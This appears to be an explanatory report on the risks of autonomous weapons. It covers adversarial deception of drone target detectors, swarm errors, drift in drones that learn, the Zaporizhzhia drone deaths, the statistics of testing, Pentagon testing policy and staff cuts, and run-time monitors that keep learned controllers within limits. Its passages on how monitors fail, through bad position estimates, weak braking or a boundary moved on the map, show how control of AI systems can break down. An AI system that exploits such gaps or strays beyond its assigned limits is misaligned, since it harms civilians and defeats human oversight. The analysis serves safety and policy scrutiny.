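Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. A detector may be right on 99 of every 100 ordinary scenes, but an opponent, unlike a change in the weather, can deliberately search for the kind of scene it gets wrong. If the opponent finds that kind of scene and reproduces it across the battlefield, the detector may be wrong most of the time.

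The attacking side might see its drones reporting excellent results while the enemy's strength stays the same. This mismatch could go unnoticed for days, particularly if the drones send back no video. The weapon's confidence score is a poor guide to whether it has been deceived, because a good deception produces a high score. Comparing different kinds of sensor helps more, since a decoy has to resemble the real target on all of them. Disagreement between a camera and a heat sensor can reveal that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which sensor is correct.

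Jamming is easier to detect than deception because the weapon loses a signal. It can also lead designers to make weapons more autonomous. The ordinary Molniya drone needs a radio link to an operator, which Ukraine can jam and its drone detectors can pick up. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) explains that the AI version operates without the link, leaving no control signal to jam. Without the link, the operator also can't correct the weapon's mistakes.

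### From a correct sighting to a wrong attack

Once the drone has found a launcher, its planner chooses a route to it. Engineers may represent limits on the route as penalties that the planner weighs against the value of a target. If crossing the river carries a penalty of five points and a launcher is worth ten, the planner will send the drone across whenever the only launcher it can reach is on the far bank, even though the commander meant the river as a boundary.

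A drone leaving its permitted area would look purposeful to people watching it on a map. A weapon can detect this kind of departure more easily than most others, because it only has to compare its position with a stored boundary. But the check fails if the weapon's estimate of its position is wrong, so a navigation error can put a drone outside the area while its records show it inside.

The scene around a target can change between the drone committing to a strike and arriving. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to reach a target one kilometre away, and a person on foot can cover about 50 metres in that time. If the software tracks only the launcher after committing to it, it will continue the attack even if a group of people walks up to the launcher. Software that keeps examining the surroundings can notice them and abandon the attack, provided it can still break off.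 The flight can also go wrong, for example if the drone hits a building on the way. Bystanders would see the crash, but an operator with a working video link might see only the picture stop.

### Several drones at once

A group of drones can depart from its assignment even when every member follows its own rules correctly. Suppose one vehicle in ten in the woodland is a launcher, and the drone's detector is four times as likely to flag a launcher as any other vehicle. One report then raises the probability that a vehicle is a launcher from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. Five independent reports would raise it to about 99.1 per cent, just above the 0.99 threshold from the earlier calculation.

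Reports from five drones with the same software are not independent. If the drones view the same logging truck from similar angles, whatever caused the first to misidentify it will probably cause the others to make the same error. In the worst case, the five reports provide no more evidence than one, and the true probability is still about 31 per cent. A swarm that combines them as if they were independent will be far too confident and will attack on very little evidence.

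Groups of drones can also fail by doing too little. If each drone leaves a target to whichever neighbour is closer, and their position estimates are slightly wrong, they may all pass it by. Under a different rule, the whole group may converge on one launcher and leave the rest alone. In both cases, nobody ordered the group's behaviour, and each drone's log shows sensible decisions. A single drone is unlikely to detect the fault, because it arises only from how the drones' decisions combine. Detecting it would require monitoring the whole group, for example by counting how many drones have committed to one object or by tracing shared reports back to their original sighting.

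Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. The opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that the law of war treats each attack as the result of a separate decision, whereas a swarm's attacks emerge from interactions between sensors and platforms. In the logging truck example, investigators could find the rule for combining reports, but no single drone that made the decision.

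### Changes that accumulate through learning

All of these faults can occur in a weapon whose software stays the same. If the weapon keeps learning, its behaviour can also drift from what people approved. Retraining between missions can produce the same effect more slowly.

An adaptive weapon can start to drift because of how its training data is collected. Suppose a drone assigned to attack launchers records every object it destroys as a confirmed launcher, because nobody inspects the wreckage. If it hits a logging truck, the next version is trained on that truck as an example of a launcher and becomes more likely to hit another. Failures to attack real launchers are also hard to correct. They may never be detected, so the records contain far more information about the attacks the drone made than about those it should have made.

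Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a detector begins with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and each update raises the rate by a twentieth of its current value. A tester who compares each version only with the previous one might accept every update, even though the rate would be about 4.3 per cent after 30 updates.

Because the change is gradual, people at the front may notice only that the drones have become "jumpier", or that two units' drones no longer behave alike. The system is unlikely to detect the change itself if the standards it uses to judge new results have also drifted. Developers would see the change if they ran every version on a fixed set of test images, kept out of training, and compared the results with those of the first version. Even then, the images may show only what the battlefield looked like when they were collected.

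### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin (41) and Roman Karpii (48). A New York Times investigation published on 24 August concluded that an experimental AI system had controlled the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigation's evidence.

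The drone was an AI version of the Molniya. Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the strike, Beskrestnov warned that Russian forces had begun using the AI Molniya there in large numbers (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). On 6 July the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. They do not seem to have been coordinating by radio, so this was probably not a failure of swarm behaviour.

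Investigators examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the data was not encrypted. Experts could view stored images of the terrain, as well as code that they said showed the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

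Much of this evidence comes from one side in the war, but some has outside support. Reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the computers were its products, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, so the evidence that these drones could select targets is stronger than the evidence of what that drone selected in its last seconds.

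Accounts differ on whether human operators or the drone chose the final target. Meduza reports that investigators believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone picks its final target, for instance propane tanks. The Insider reports that operators directed the drone to a specific station and that it selected a target by itself during the last stretch. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece, also attributes the choice to the AI. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, however, writes that human operators programmed the drone to destroy the propane tanks.

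The two versions may describe the same process. Somebody had to train the system to recognise propane tanks, and somebody chose the station. It is unclear whether the operators told this drone to attack tanks on this flight, or whether tanks were one entry on a general list that the software could choose from. According to Lenta.ru, Beskrestnov said that people load the characteristics of the desired targets, including certain buildings and vehicles, into the Molniya beforehand, which fits either possibility. The flight's mission settings could resolve the question if investigators recovered them.

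The difference affects how the weapon is classified. If the operators assigned the tanks at one station, they arguably selected a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. If they assigned only the station and the software chose among the objects there, the drone was an autonomous weapon with no supervisor.

The choice of tanks did not clearly depart from the assignment in either version. The drone was either pursuing the object its operators had named or making the kind of choice they had launched it to make. The departure came afterwards, when the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target, close to civilians sheltering there. Its assignment did not include hitting the building, so this was a failure in the final approach. The software may or may not have registered the obstacle.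 The drone had no antenna, so it could not have reported the obstacle, and no operator could have called off the attack.

Whether the deaths were also an unintended engagement depends on what the Russian commander wanted, and none of these accounts includes the orders. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". That may be true, but in every detailed account people also chose the petrol station. If the drone had cleared the building and hit the propane tanks, it would have carried out its assignment, and the explosion could have killed the same three people or more.

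## What testing can show before a weapon is fielded

The Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had failed to get round a building. Testers can look for that kind of fault by flying a drone past buildings a few dozen times. It is much harder to show that a drone almost never mistakes a logging truck for a missile launcher, because the mistake may happen once in thousands of flights, or only in a kind of place where nobody has flown it.

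### From the simulator to the front

Testing usually starts in simulation, where engineers can fly thousands of missions overnight without endangering anyone. They can find planning errors, and see how a group of drones behaves before they build the drones. Developmental testing comes next. It aims to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements, according to the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon. Engineers fly the real weapon on a range, where they control many of the conditions and can record what the software detected and decided.

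In operational testing, soldiers use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the test range allows, preferably against people playing an enemy who jams and deceives it. This may be the first chance to see how an adaptive weapon behaves when used by people who did not build it.

Monitoring after fielding can catch problems that earlier stages missed, including those caused by unplanned uses. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for buildings and other fixed targets. Crews later worked out for themselves how to use it against moving vehicles. If commanders gave an autonomous weapon a new job, its software would have to handle the change, and the earlier tests might not show whether it could.

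Every stage depends on testable requirements. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. For example, if the requirement is to hit objects that look like launchers, a drone that attacks burnt-out wrecks can pass every stage.

### How much a clean record proves

When failures are rare, testers may have nothing to go on but a series of trials in which nothing went wrong. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* of them are clean is

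(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians then find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Any higher rate would make the record even less likely, so they treat this one as a 95 per cent upper bound. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

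*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, and 300 show that it is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 600 days at 50 trials a day. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total, with no second failure.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A drone that completes 300 test flights without a failure may fail far less often than once in 100 flights, but 300 flights are too few to establish that. If an army then launches 10,000 of these drones, about 100 failures would be consistent with the test record.

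A clean test record can be misleading if developers tested several versions to get it. A drone that fails in 3 per cent of flights has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. If developers put 20 versions through this test, all with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 62 per cent. Fixing and retesting is still a sensible way to develop a weapon, but the version that passes needs a fresh set of trials. If it still fails in 3 per cent of flights, another 100 flights would reveal at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time.

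### Why the count means less in war

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon, but both assumptions are less reliable in war.

Trials are not independent if they share a cause of success or failure. Suppose testers make 100 flights on each of 300 days, for a total of 30,000. If the weather, vehicles and camera angles on any one day are so alike that the drone either succeeds on every flight that day or fails on every one, the testers have only 300 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Failures in combat can cluster for the same reason. If every drone with the same software mistakes the same decoy for a target, 100 failures could occur in one afternoon even if the average is one in 10,000 flights.

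Making the trials representative is even harder. The Pentagon's guidebook lists factors including wind, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy's actions, and estimates that they could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Testers don't have to try them all, but they can't sample them at random as pollsters sample voters, because nobody has a list of the situations a future war will produce. The enemy will also try to create the situations in which the weapon does worst.

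Suppose a drone fails less than once in 10,000 flights on the test range. In war, one flight in 100 encounters a type of camouflage that was not on the range, and the drone fails on half of those flights. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.5 per cent, 50 times the limit suggested by the tests, and no number of extra flights on the same range would reveal this. If the enemy notices and uses the camouflage more widely, so that half of all flights encounter it, the same drone fails on about 25 per cent of flights. Its failure rate therefore depends partly on what the enemy does.

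A software update also weakens the evidence, because the clean flights were flown with the old version. Developers who change one part of a route planner can sometimes show that everything else works as before. But retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input, so the count of clean trials may have to go back to zero. If developers released an update every two weeks and testers flew 50 times a day, each version would get 700 flights, enough for a bound of about 1 in 230.

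Testers can still use some of the evidence from the old version if they run both versions on the same recorded scenes and examine every disagreement. This works well for a detector that only labels images but less well for a whole mission, because a drone that turns left where the old version turned right will encounter scenes that nobody recorded.

### What simulation and mathematical proof add

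A simulator makes it practical to run 30,000 trials. A million simulated missions without a failure would support an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only for missions in the simulator. The agents in the AlphaDogfight contest received their opponent's position without sensor noise, so their simulated fights could not show how they would cope with a noisy sensor, however many were run. The European Defence Agency, in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, calls it a significant risk that developers build military AI in test environments isolated from the real world.

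Pentagon policy requires people to check a simulation against reality and approve it for a specific use. For example, testers might fly 200 real missions and then simulate the same ones. If the drone misses 2 per cent of targets in the simulator and 6 per cent on the range, the simulator is too easy. But testers can make this comparison only in conditions they can create on the range, and they need the simulator most for conditions they can't create there.

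Simulation is better at finding failures than at measuring how often they occur. A search program can vary the weather, the camera angle and the position of vehicles, and concentrate on scenes where the detector's confidence drops. A thousand such runs may reveal a failure that would take millions of random trials to find. The search does not produce a failure rate, because it favours hard cases, but engineers can work on the failures it finds. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a booklet for non-specialists, advises testers to try to make a system misbehave, and adds that if they find no evidence against it, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

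In formal verification, engineers describe the software mathematically and prove that it has a certain property in every case the description covers. They might prove, for instance, that a drone's flight software never orders a route across the river, whatever its detector reports. Test flights could not establish this, however many were flown, because they only sample the possible cases.

The proof depends on its assumptions, however. Suppose the software turns the drone round 50 metres before the river, and the proof assumes that the navigation error never exceeds 30 metres. If jamming causes an error of 200 metres, the drone can cross the river even though the proof contains no mistake.

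Formal verification also requires engineers to state the property they want to prove in mathematical terms. That is easy for "stay west of this line", but nobody knows how to write "do not attack civilians" as a condition on the pixels in an image. For a neural network, engineers can sometimes prove that no small change to the pixels of one image would change the label the network gives it. This rules out some forms of deception for that image, but it does not show that the label is correct, and a picture of the same object from the other side needs a new proof. Formal verification is therefore more useful for the fixed limits around an adaptive weapon than for its judgement about targets.

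### Retesting after a change

The main US rules on testing these weapons are in Section 3 of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. They apply however the military buys the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's central test office oversees it. The 2023 version requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and repeated tests of the weapon's resistance to cyber-attack. Testers must also analyse unanticipated "emergent behavior", which arises from the way parts interact. For example, each drone in a group might leave the same target to a neighbour. After the first operational tests, the military must keep collecting data and check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features.

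How much retesting a change needs depends on two technical terms. An *operating state* is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A *state transition matrix* describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. Consider a reusable drone that carries several small bombs and has four states: flying to its search area (transit), searching, attacking and returning. Its matrix might look like this:

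| From | To transit | To search | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

The drone can make six of the 12 possible changes of state. Once it starts to return, it can do nothing else, so a commander knows that a returning drone has finished attacking.

Suppose an update lets the drone attack a launcher that it notices on the way home. The update adds no new state and changes only one "No" in the matrix to a "Yes". But the drone can now go from returning to attacking, and then from attacking to searching, after its mission should have ended. Testers who checked only the step from returning to attacking could miss this. The department therefore states that a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. A new or revised state needs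 additional tests tailored to that state.

There is much more to test when drones operate in groups. Ten drones, each in one of four states, can be in more than a million combinations of states (4¹⁰). Testers can't stage them all on a range, so they have to rely on simulation to choose which ones to test in real flights.

Section 3 also requires tests before fielding to confirm that developers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A fix needs less retesting when the old version has a known fault, which reduces the apparent conflict between rapid correction and thorough testing. Suppose a fielded drone attacks the wrong object once in 100 flights and developers have a possible fix. They don't need 30,000 clean trials to justify using it. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on its rate of wrong attacks is about 1 in 100, which is good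 evidence that it is no worse than the old version in the conditions tested.

### Why continuous learning is harder to test

Rules like these suit a weapon that is updated in steps, because its developers can freeze a version, test it, compare it with the previous one, and withdraw it if it performs badly in service. A weapon that learns continuously may have changed before the testers finish.

Operating states are difficult to define for testing. If the states are only broad activities such as searching and attacking, learning can change which objects cause the drone to attack without changing the matrix, so the most important change would not count as a new state. If a state includes everything the model has learned, every update creates a new state that testers have to examine. A drone that updated itself after every flight would have only one flight per version, and one flight without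 a failure shows only that the failure rate is below 95 per cent.

The Pentagon's guidebook says that tests of adaptive systems provide "only a snapshot" of their performance, though it adds that the problem is not yet widespread. It describes an autonomous vehicle that learns to avoid brown surfaces after getting stuck on fallen branches. Testers might barely notice the change, but it could affect how the vehicle crosses any brown ground. The guidebook also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. What a system has learned about rare situations is especially vulnerable. For example, a drone that spent months over empty fields might lose its ability to recognise a school bus.

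Testers could examine the learning process instead of any one version of the weapon. They would start with identical copies, give each a different series of missions, and then test them all on the same scenes. Each trial would be a whole learning history, so showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 histories end badly would take about 30,000 trials, which only simulation could supply. Some histories would also have to include an enemy who arranges the weapon's experience to teach it something false.

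Retraining only between missions, with tests before the next flight, avoids most of these problems at the price of slower adaptation.

### The Pentagon's manual and its test office

The Department of Defense gives more detailed instructions in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Heron Systems used reinforcement learning to train its winning dogfight agent. Section 3 would still apply to a weapon trained that way, but testers would have less guidance on how to comply.

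The manual divides data into four sets. Developers use one to train a model and another to tune it. They share a third with the testers to evaluate the finished model. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, and it must include examples unlike the training data. If developers could see the fourth set, they might, even unintentionally, build a model that did well on those scenes and badly elsewhere.

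Test plans must state when and how often a model trains, including during the tests. Testers must document unexpected behaviour and evaluate how well users can predict the weapon's actions, even outside its expected limits. After fielding, they must help detect changes in the incoming data and support rollback to an earlier version. These measures are sensible responses to distribution shift and drift, but they need people to carry them out.

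In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of Pentagon AI projects that included target-recognition weapons. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts there, arguing in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a Department of Defense memorandum, that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office had 94 employees at the time, according to The Washington Times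 (2025), and the order limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

GAO counted authorised posts rather than employees, and found that the testing office's civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Senator Warren and other members of Congress cite these figures in a letter to Hegseth, and add that the number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). On these figures, the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six.

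The cuts only partly explain the shorter list. Some programmes left it because their testing was complete, or because the military cancelled or merged them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds*. The effect of the cuts on the remaining programmes is clearer. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff had taken on more work than they could handle, some of it in fields where they lacked expertise. One of these fields was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that leads armies to want autonomous weapons. Defense News notes that GAO identified a risk but did not find a fielded weapon with a fault that testers had missed.

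For adaptive weapons, the cuts still matter after the first tests. Under Section 3, this office directs data collection from fielded weapons and decides on tests of new operating states. Frequent updates require more of these decisions, and the office now has far fewer people to make them.

Outsiders also now have more difficulty checking the results. By 31 July 2026 all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. The report for the 2025 financial year had identified gaps in the open-air ranges for testing long-range, networked attacks, so realistic tests of some weapons may be difficult even with enough staff. A Senate defence bill that NOTUS described in June 2026 would require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

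Britain has set ambitious requirements for military artificial intelligence (AI) before finishing the tools to meet them. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to all of the ministry's projects that include AI. A cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. The ministry judges compliance by how a system does its job, not by what the job is, so it does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. This gives engineers freedom, but it means that judging compliance depends heavily on the evidence for each system. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of putting the directive into effect.

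### Whether field data can replace trials

One argument for fielding weapons sooner is that war changes quickly. According to *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), armies buy vehicles and aircraft over decades but may need to update the software in days or hours. The paper cites Ukraine as evidence that rapid software changes can affect results on the battlefield within months. The enemy would have changed tactics by the end of a 600-day series of test flights, so even excellent evidence from those flights would be out of date. During the tests, soldiers would also be without a weapon that might have saved some of their lives.

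Field data also has a statistical advantage because it comes from the conditions in which the weapon is used. An army that flies 1,000 missions a day could collect data from 30,000 missions in a month, including encounters with decoys that testers had not thought of.

But a mission counts as a clean trial only if somebody observes it, and drones without a video link may leave nothing to observe. Suppose only one wrongful strike in ten ever comes to light. If an army learns of none in *n* missions, the upper bound on the rate of all wrongful strikes is about 30/*n*, not 3/*n*, and the army needs 300,000 missions to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. Failures in combat also do more harm than failures in testing. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100 flights, 300 flights will destroy about three dummy trucks on a range, but about three real trucks with people inside in combat.

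Critics of the cuts worry about who will judge this evidence. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that a smaller test office could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight. A developer or commander who wants the weapon has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence favourably. Pressure for speed has continued. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones.

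Weapons can be fielded faster without reducing testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the methods of leading companies, which bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. The report recommended involving testers from the start, making more use of detailed digital models and getting regular feedback from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of them.

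This approach gives testers more work, because they have to examine many versions instead of one. Speed is therefore a poor reason to cut the test office, unless other testers take over its work. Sofia and colleagues recognise that the method is unfinished. They want researchers and industry to demonstrate incremental certification (approval that keeps pace with software changes) between 2027 and 2029.

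Field data is most convincing as a replacement for trials when the new software cannot yet fire. An army could run the software on drones whose operators still choose every target, and log what it would have attacked. Each disagreement with an operator would give testers a case from real combat to examine, without risking a wrongful strike by the software. Operators will sometimes be wrong, so agreement with them does not prove that a target was valid. The data would also cover only what the drones recorded on routes that people chose, so software that chose its own route could still encounter conditions missing from the record on its first mission.

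## Keeping a learning system inside fixed limits while it operates

Testers cannot try every condition in advance, but a commander may still need to be sure that a drone will stay west of a river and finish within an hour. Engineers can enforce such limits without knowing what the drone's learned software will do, by adding a separate component that checks each action during the flight and replaces any that would break a limit. This method is called run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) survey it in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* and find that it is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real-world autonomous systems.

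### How the backup controller takes over

Suppose the drone's learned controller chooses a speed and direction ten times a second. Each choice goes through the same steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as continuing east at full speed.
2. A run-time monitor predicts where the drone would be a tenth of a second later.
3. From that predicted position, the monitor simulates a simple emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.
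4. If the manoeuvre would keep the drone within its limits, the proposed action goes ahead.
5. If it would not, a backup controller takes over and carries out the manoeuvre from where the drone is now.

The manoeuvre still works at that point because the monitor checked it for this position a tenth of a second earlier. As long as the drone can recover from the position where it starts its flight, it always has a recovery manoeuvre that works.

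This is a form of the Simplex architecture, which goes back to a 1995 report on industrial computers by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi at Carnegie Mellon University. A complex program that nobody has fully verified controls the system, and a simple, well-tested one can take over from it.

The monitor does not depend on how the learned controller works, so developers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again. Retraining may reset the whole weapon's count of clean trials to zero, which is a serious problem in testing, but the evidence about the monitor and the backup controller stays valid as long as the drone's handling does not change.

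Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. It also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyber-attacks, so they advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Safe states and recoverable states

A drone's state includes its position and speed. The *safe set* contains every state in which the drone is breaking no limit at that moment. The *recoverable set* is the smaller part of the safe set from which the backup controller can keep the drone within its limits from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call these the "constraint set" and the "safe set", respectively.) In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the safe set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the recoverable set because no driver could stop it in time.

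For a drone flying straight at a boundary, the edge of the recoverable set is its stopping distance. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking *a*, this is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A drone flying at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², covers 15 metres before it starts to slow and another 90 metres while braking. The monitor therefore has to act at least 105 metres from the line. If the drone's position estimate could be off by 20 metres, the monitor has to act when the estimated distance to the line is 125 metres.

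The calculation fails if the drone brakes more weakly than engineers assumed. If a tailwind or a damaged motor cuts braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 165 metres to stop. If the monitor still acts at 105 metres, the drone will overshoot the line by 60 metres.

Many attack drones have fixed wings and cannot stop in the air, so their backup manoeuvre has to be a turn, after which they can circle inside their area. The radius of a level turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. At 30 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 92 metres. Adding the 15 metres flown during the reaction time gives 107 metres, nearly the same as for the braking drone.

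Time limits work in the same way. If an attack run takes 36 seconds, the monitor has to block any run that would start in the last 36 seconds of the permitted hour. Before an aircraft fires a missile, the monitor has to check that the missile's whole flight would stay within the limits, because it may be unable to stop the missile after launch.

### The control-barrier condition

Switching from full speed to full braking strains a machine. If the backup controller hands back control too soon, the drone may also jerk repeatedly between full speed and braking. A gentler method restricts the learned controller more and more as the drone approaches the edge of the recoverable set.

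Engineers first define a function *h*(*x*) of the drone's state *x*. It is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at the edge and negative outside. If the drone moves according to

*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

where *u* is the control action and *g*(*x*) describes its effect, the action must satisfy the control-barrier condition:

*L<sub>f</sub>h*(*x*) + *L<sub>g</sub>h*(*x*)*u* + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

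The first two terms, one from the drone's existing motion and one from the control action, add up to the rate at which *h* is changing. The function *α* rises with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The condition therefore lets the safety margin shrink quickly while it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. The software then applies the permitted action closest to the one the learned controller proposed.

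Ignoring reaction time, let the margin *h* be the distance to the line minus the distance needed for full braking, and let *α*(*h*) be *h*/2 per second. A drone flying towards the line at a steady 30 metres per second loses 30 metres of margin every second. The condition allows this while the margin is at least 60 metres, that is, until the drone is 150 metres from the line. If the drone is still at that speed 120 metres from the line, its margin is 30 metres and may shrink by only 15 metres per second, so it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 90 metres and the same speed, it has no margin left and must brake fully.

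Changing *α* would make the intervention either later and more abrupt or earlier and more gradual. With any *α*, the condition guarantees safety only for the mathematical model of the drone, which never matches the real drone exactly.

### Thirty years of work on avoiding the ground

The strongest evidence from regular service comes from a monitor that supervises human pilots, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. It uses satellite navigation and a stored terrain map to predict whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. When the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

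In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while an instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that tests ending in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. The 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560, though recoveries in the same flight are not fully independent. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These totals do not measure how often the system acted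 too late or unnecessarily, but the crashes it prevented are of a type that accounts for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities.

Limits are harder to enforce on an autonomous weapon than in Auto GCAS, which only has to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. The ground does not move and is not disguised, and one manoeuvre avoids nearly all of it. Auto GCAS is also designed not to act if a sensor it relies on fails, leaving the pilot to keep flying. That would be a poor response on an uncrewed drone, because it would leave the learned controller with no limits.

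Even avoiding collisions is complicated for a drone that attacks by crashing into its target. Its collision monitor has to permit the final dive, which removes the protection when the drone is closest to buildings.

### False interventions and lost ground

The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

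To find out what pilots would accept, researchers in 1995 had them dive at the ground from various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

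False alarms are hard to avoid because a monitor checks so often. At ten checks a second, a drone's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if only one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the backup controller will take over needlessly three or four times an hour on average. Engineers can reduce this by requiring several alarms in a row, but the drone keeps moving during the extra checks. At 30 metres per second, it travels 15 metres during five more checks.

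Cautious limits also reduce the area in which a weapon can work. Suppose a commander assigns a drone a square one kilometre across. The drone has to slow down or turn near the edges, so it can fly at full speed in every direction only in the middle.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Share of the square open to flight in any direction | Share with 20 m of position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 94% | 86% |
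| 30 m/s | 105 m | 62% | 56% |
| 60 m/s | 390 m | 5% | 3% |

A fast drone needs a much larger area than a slow one because it must start turning back farther from the boundary, unless its commander accepts some risk that it will cross. An enemy who notices where the drones turn back could place launchers in the strip they avoid. If a unit moved the boundary on the drone's map beyond the one its commander approved, the monitor would enforce the wrong boundary even though it was working correctly.

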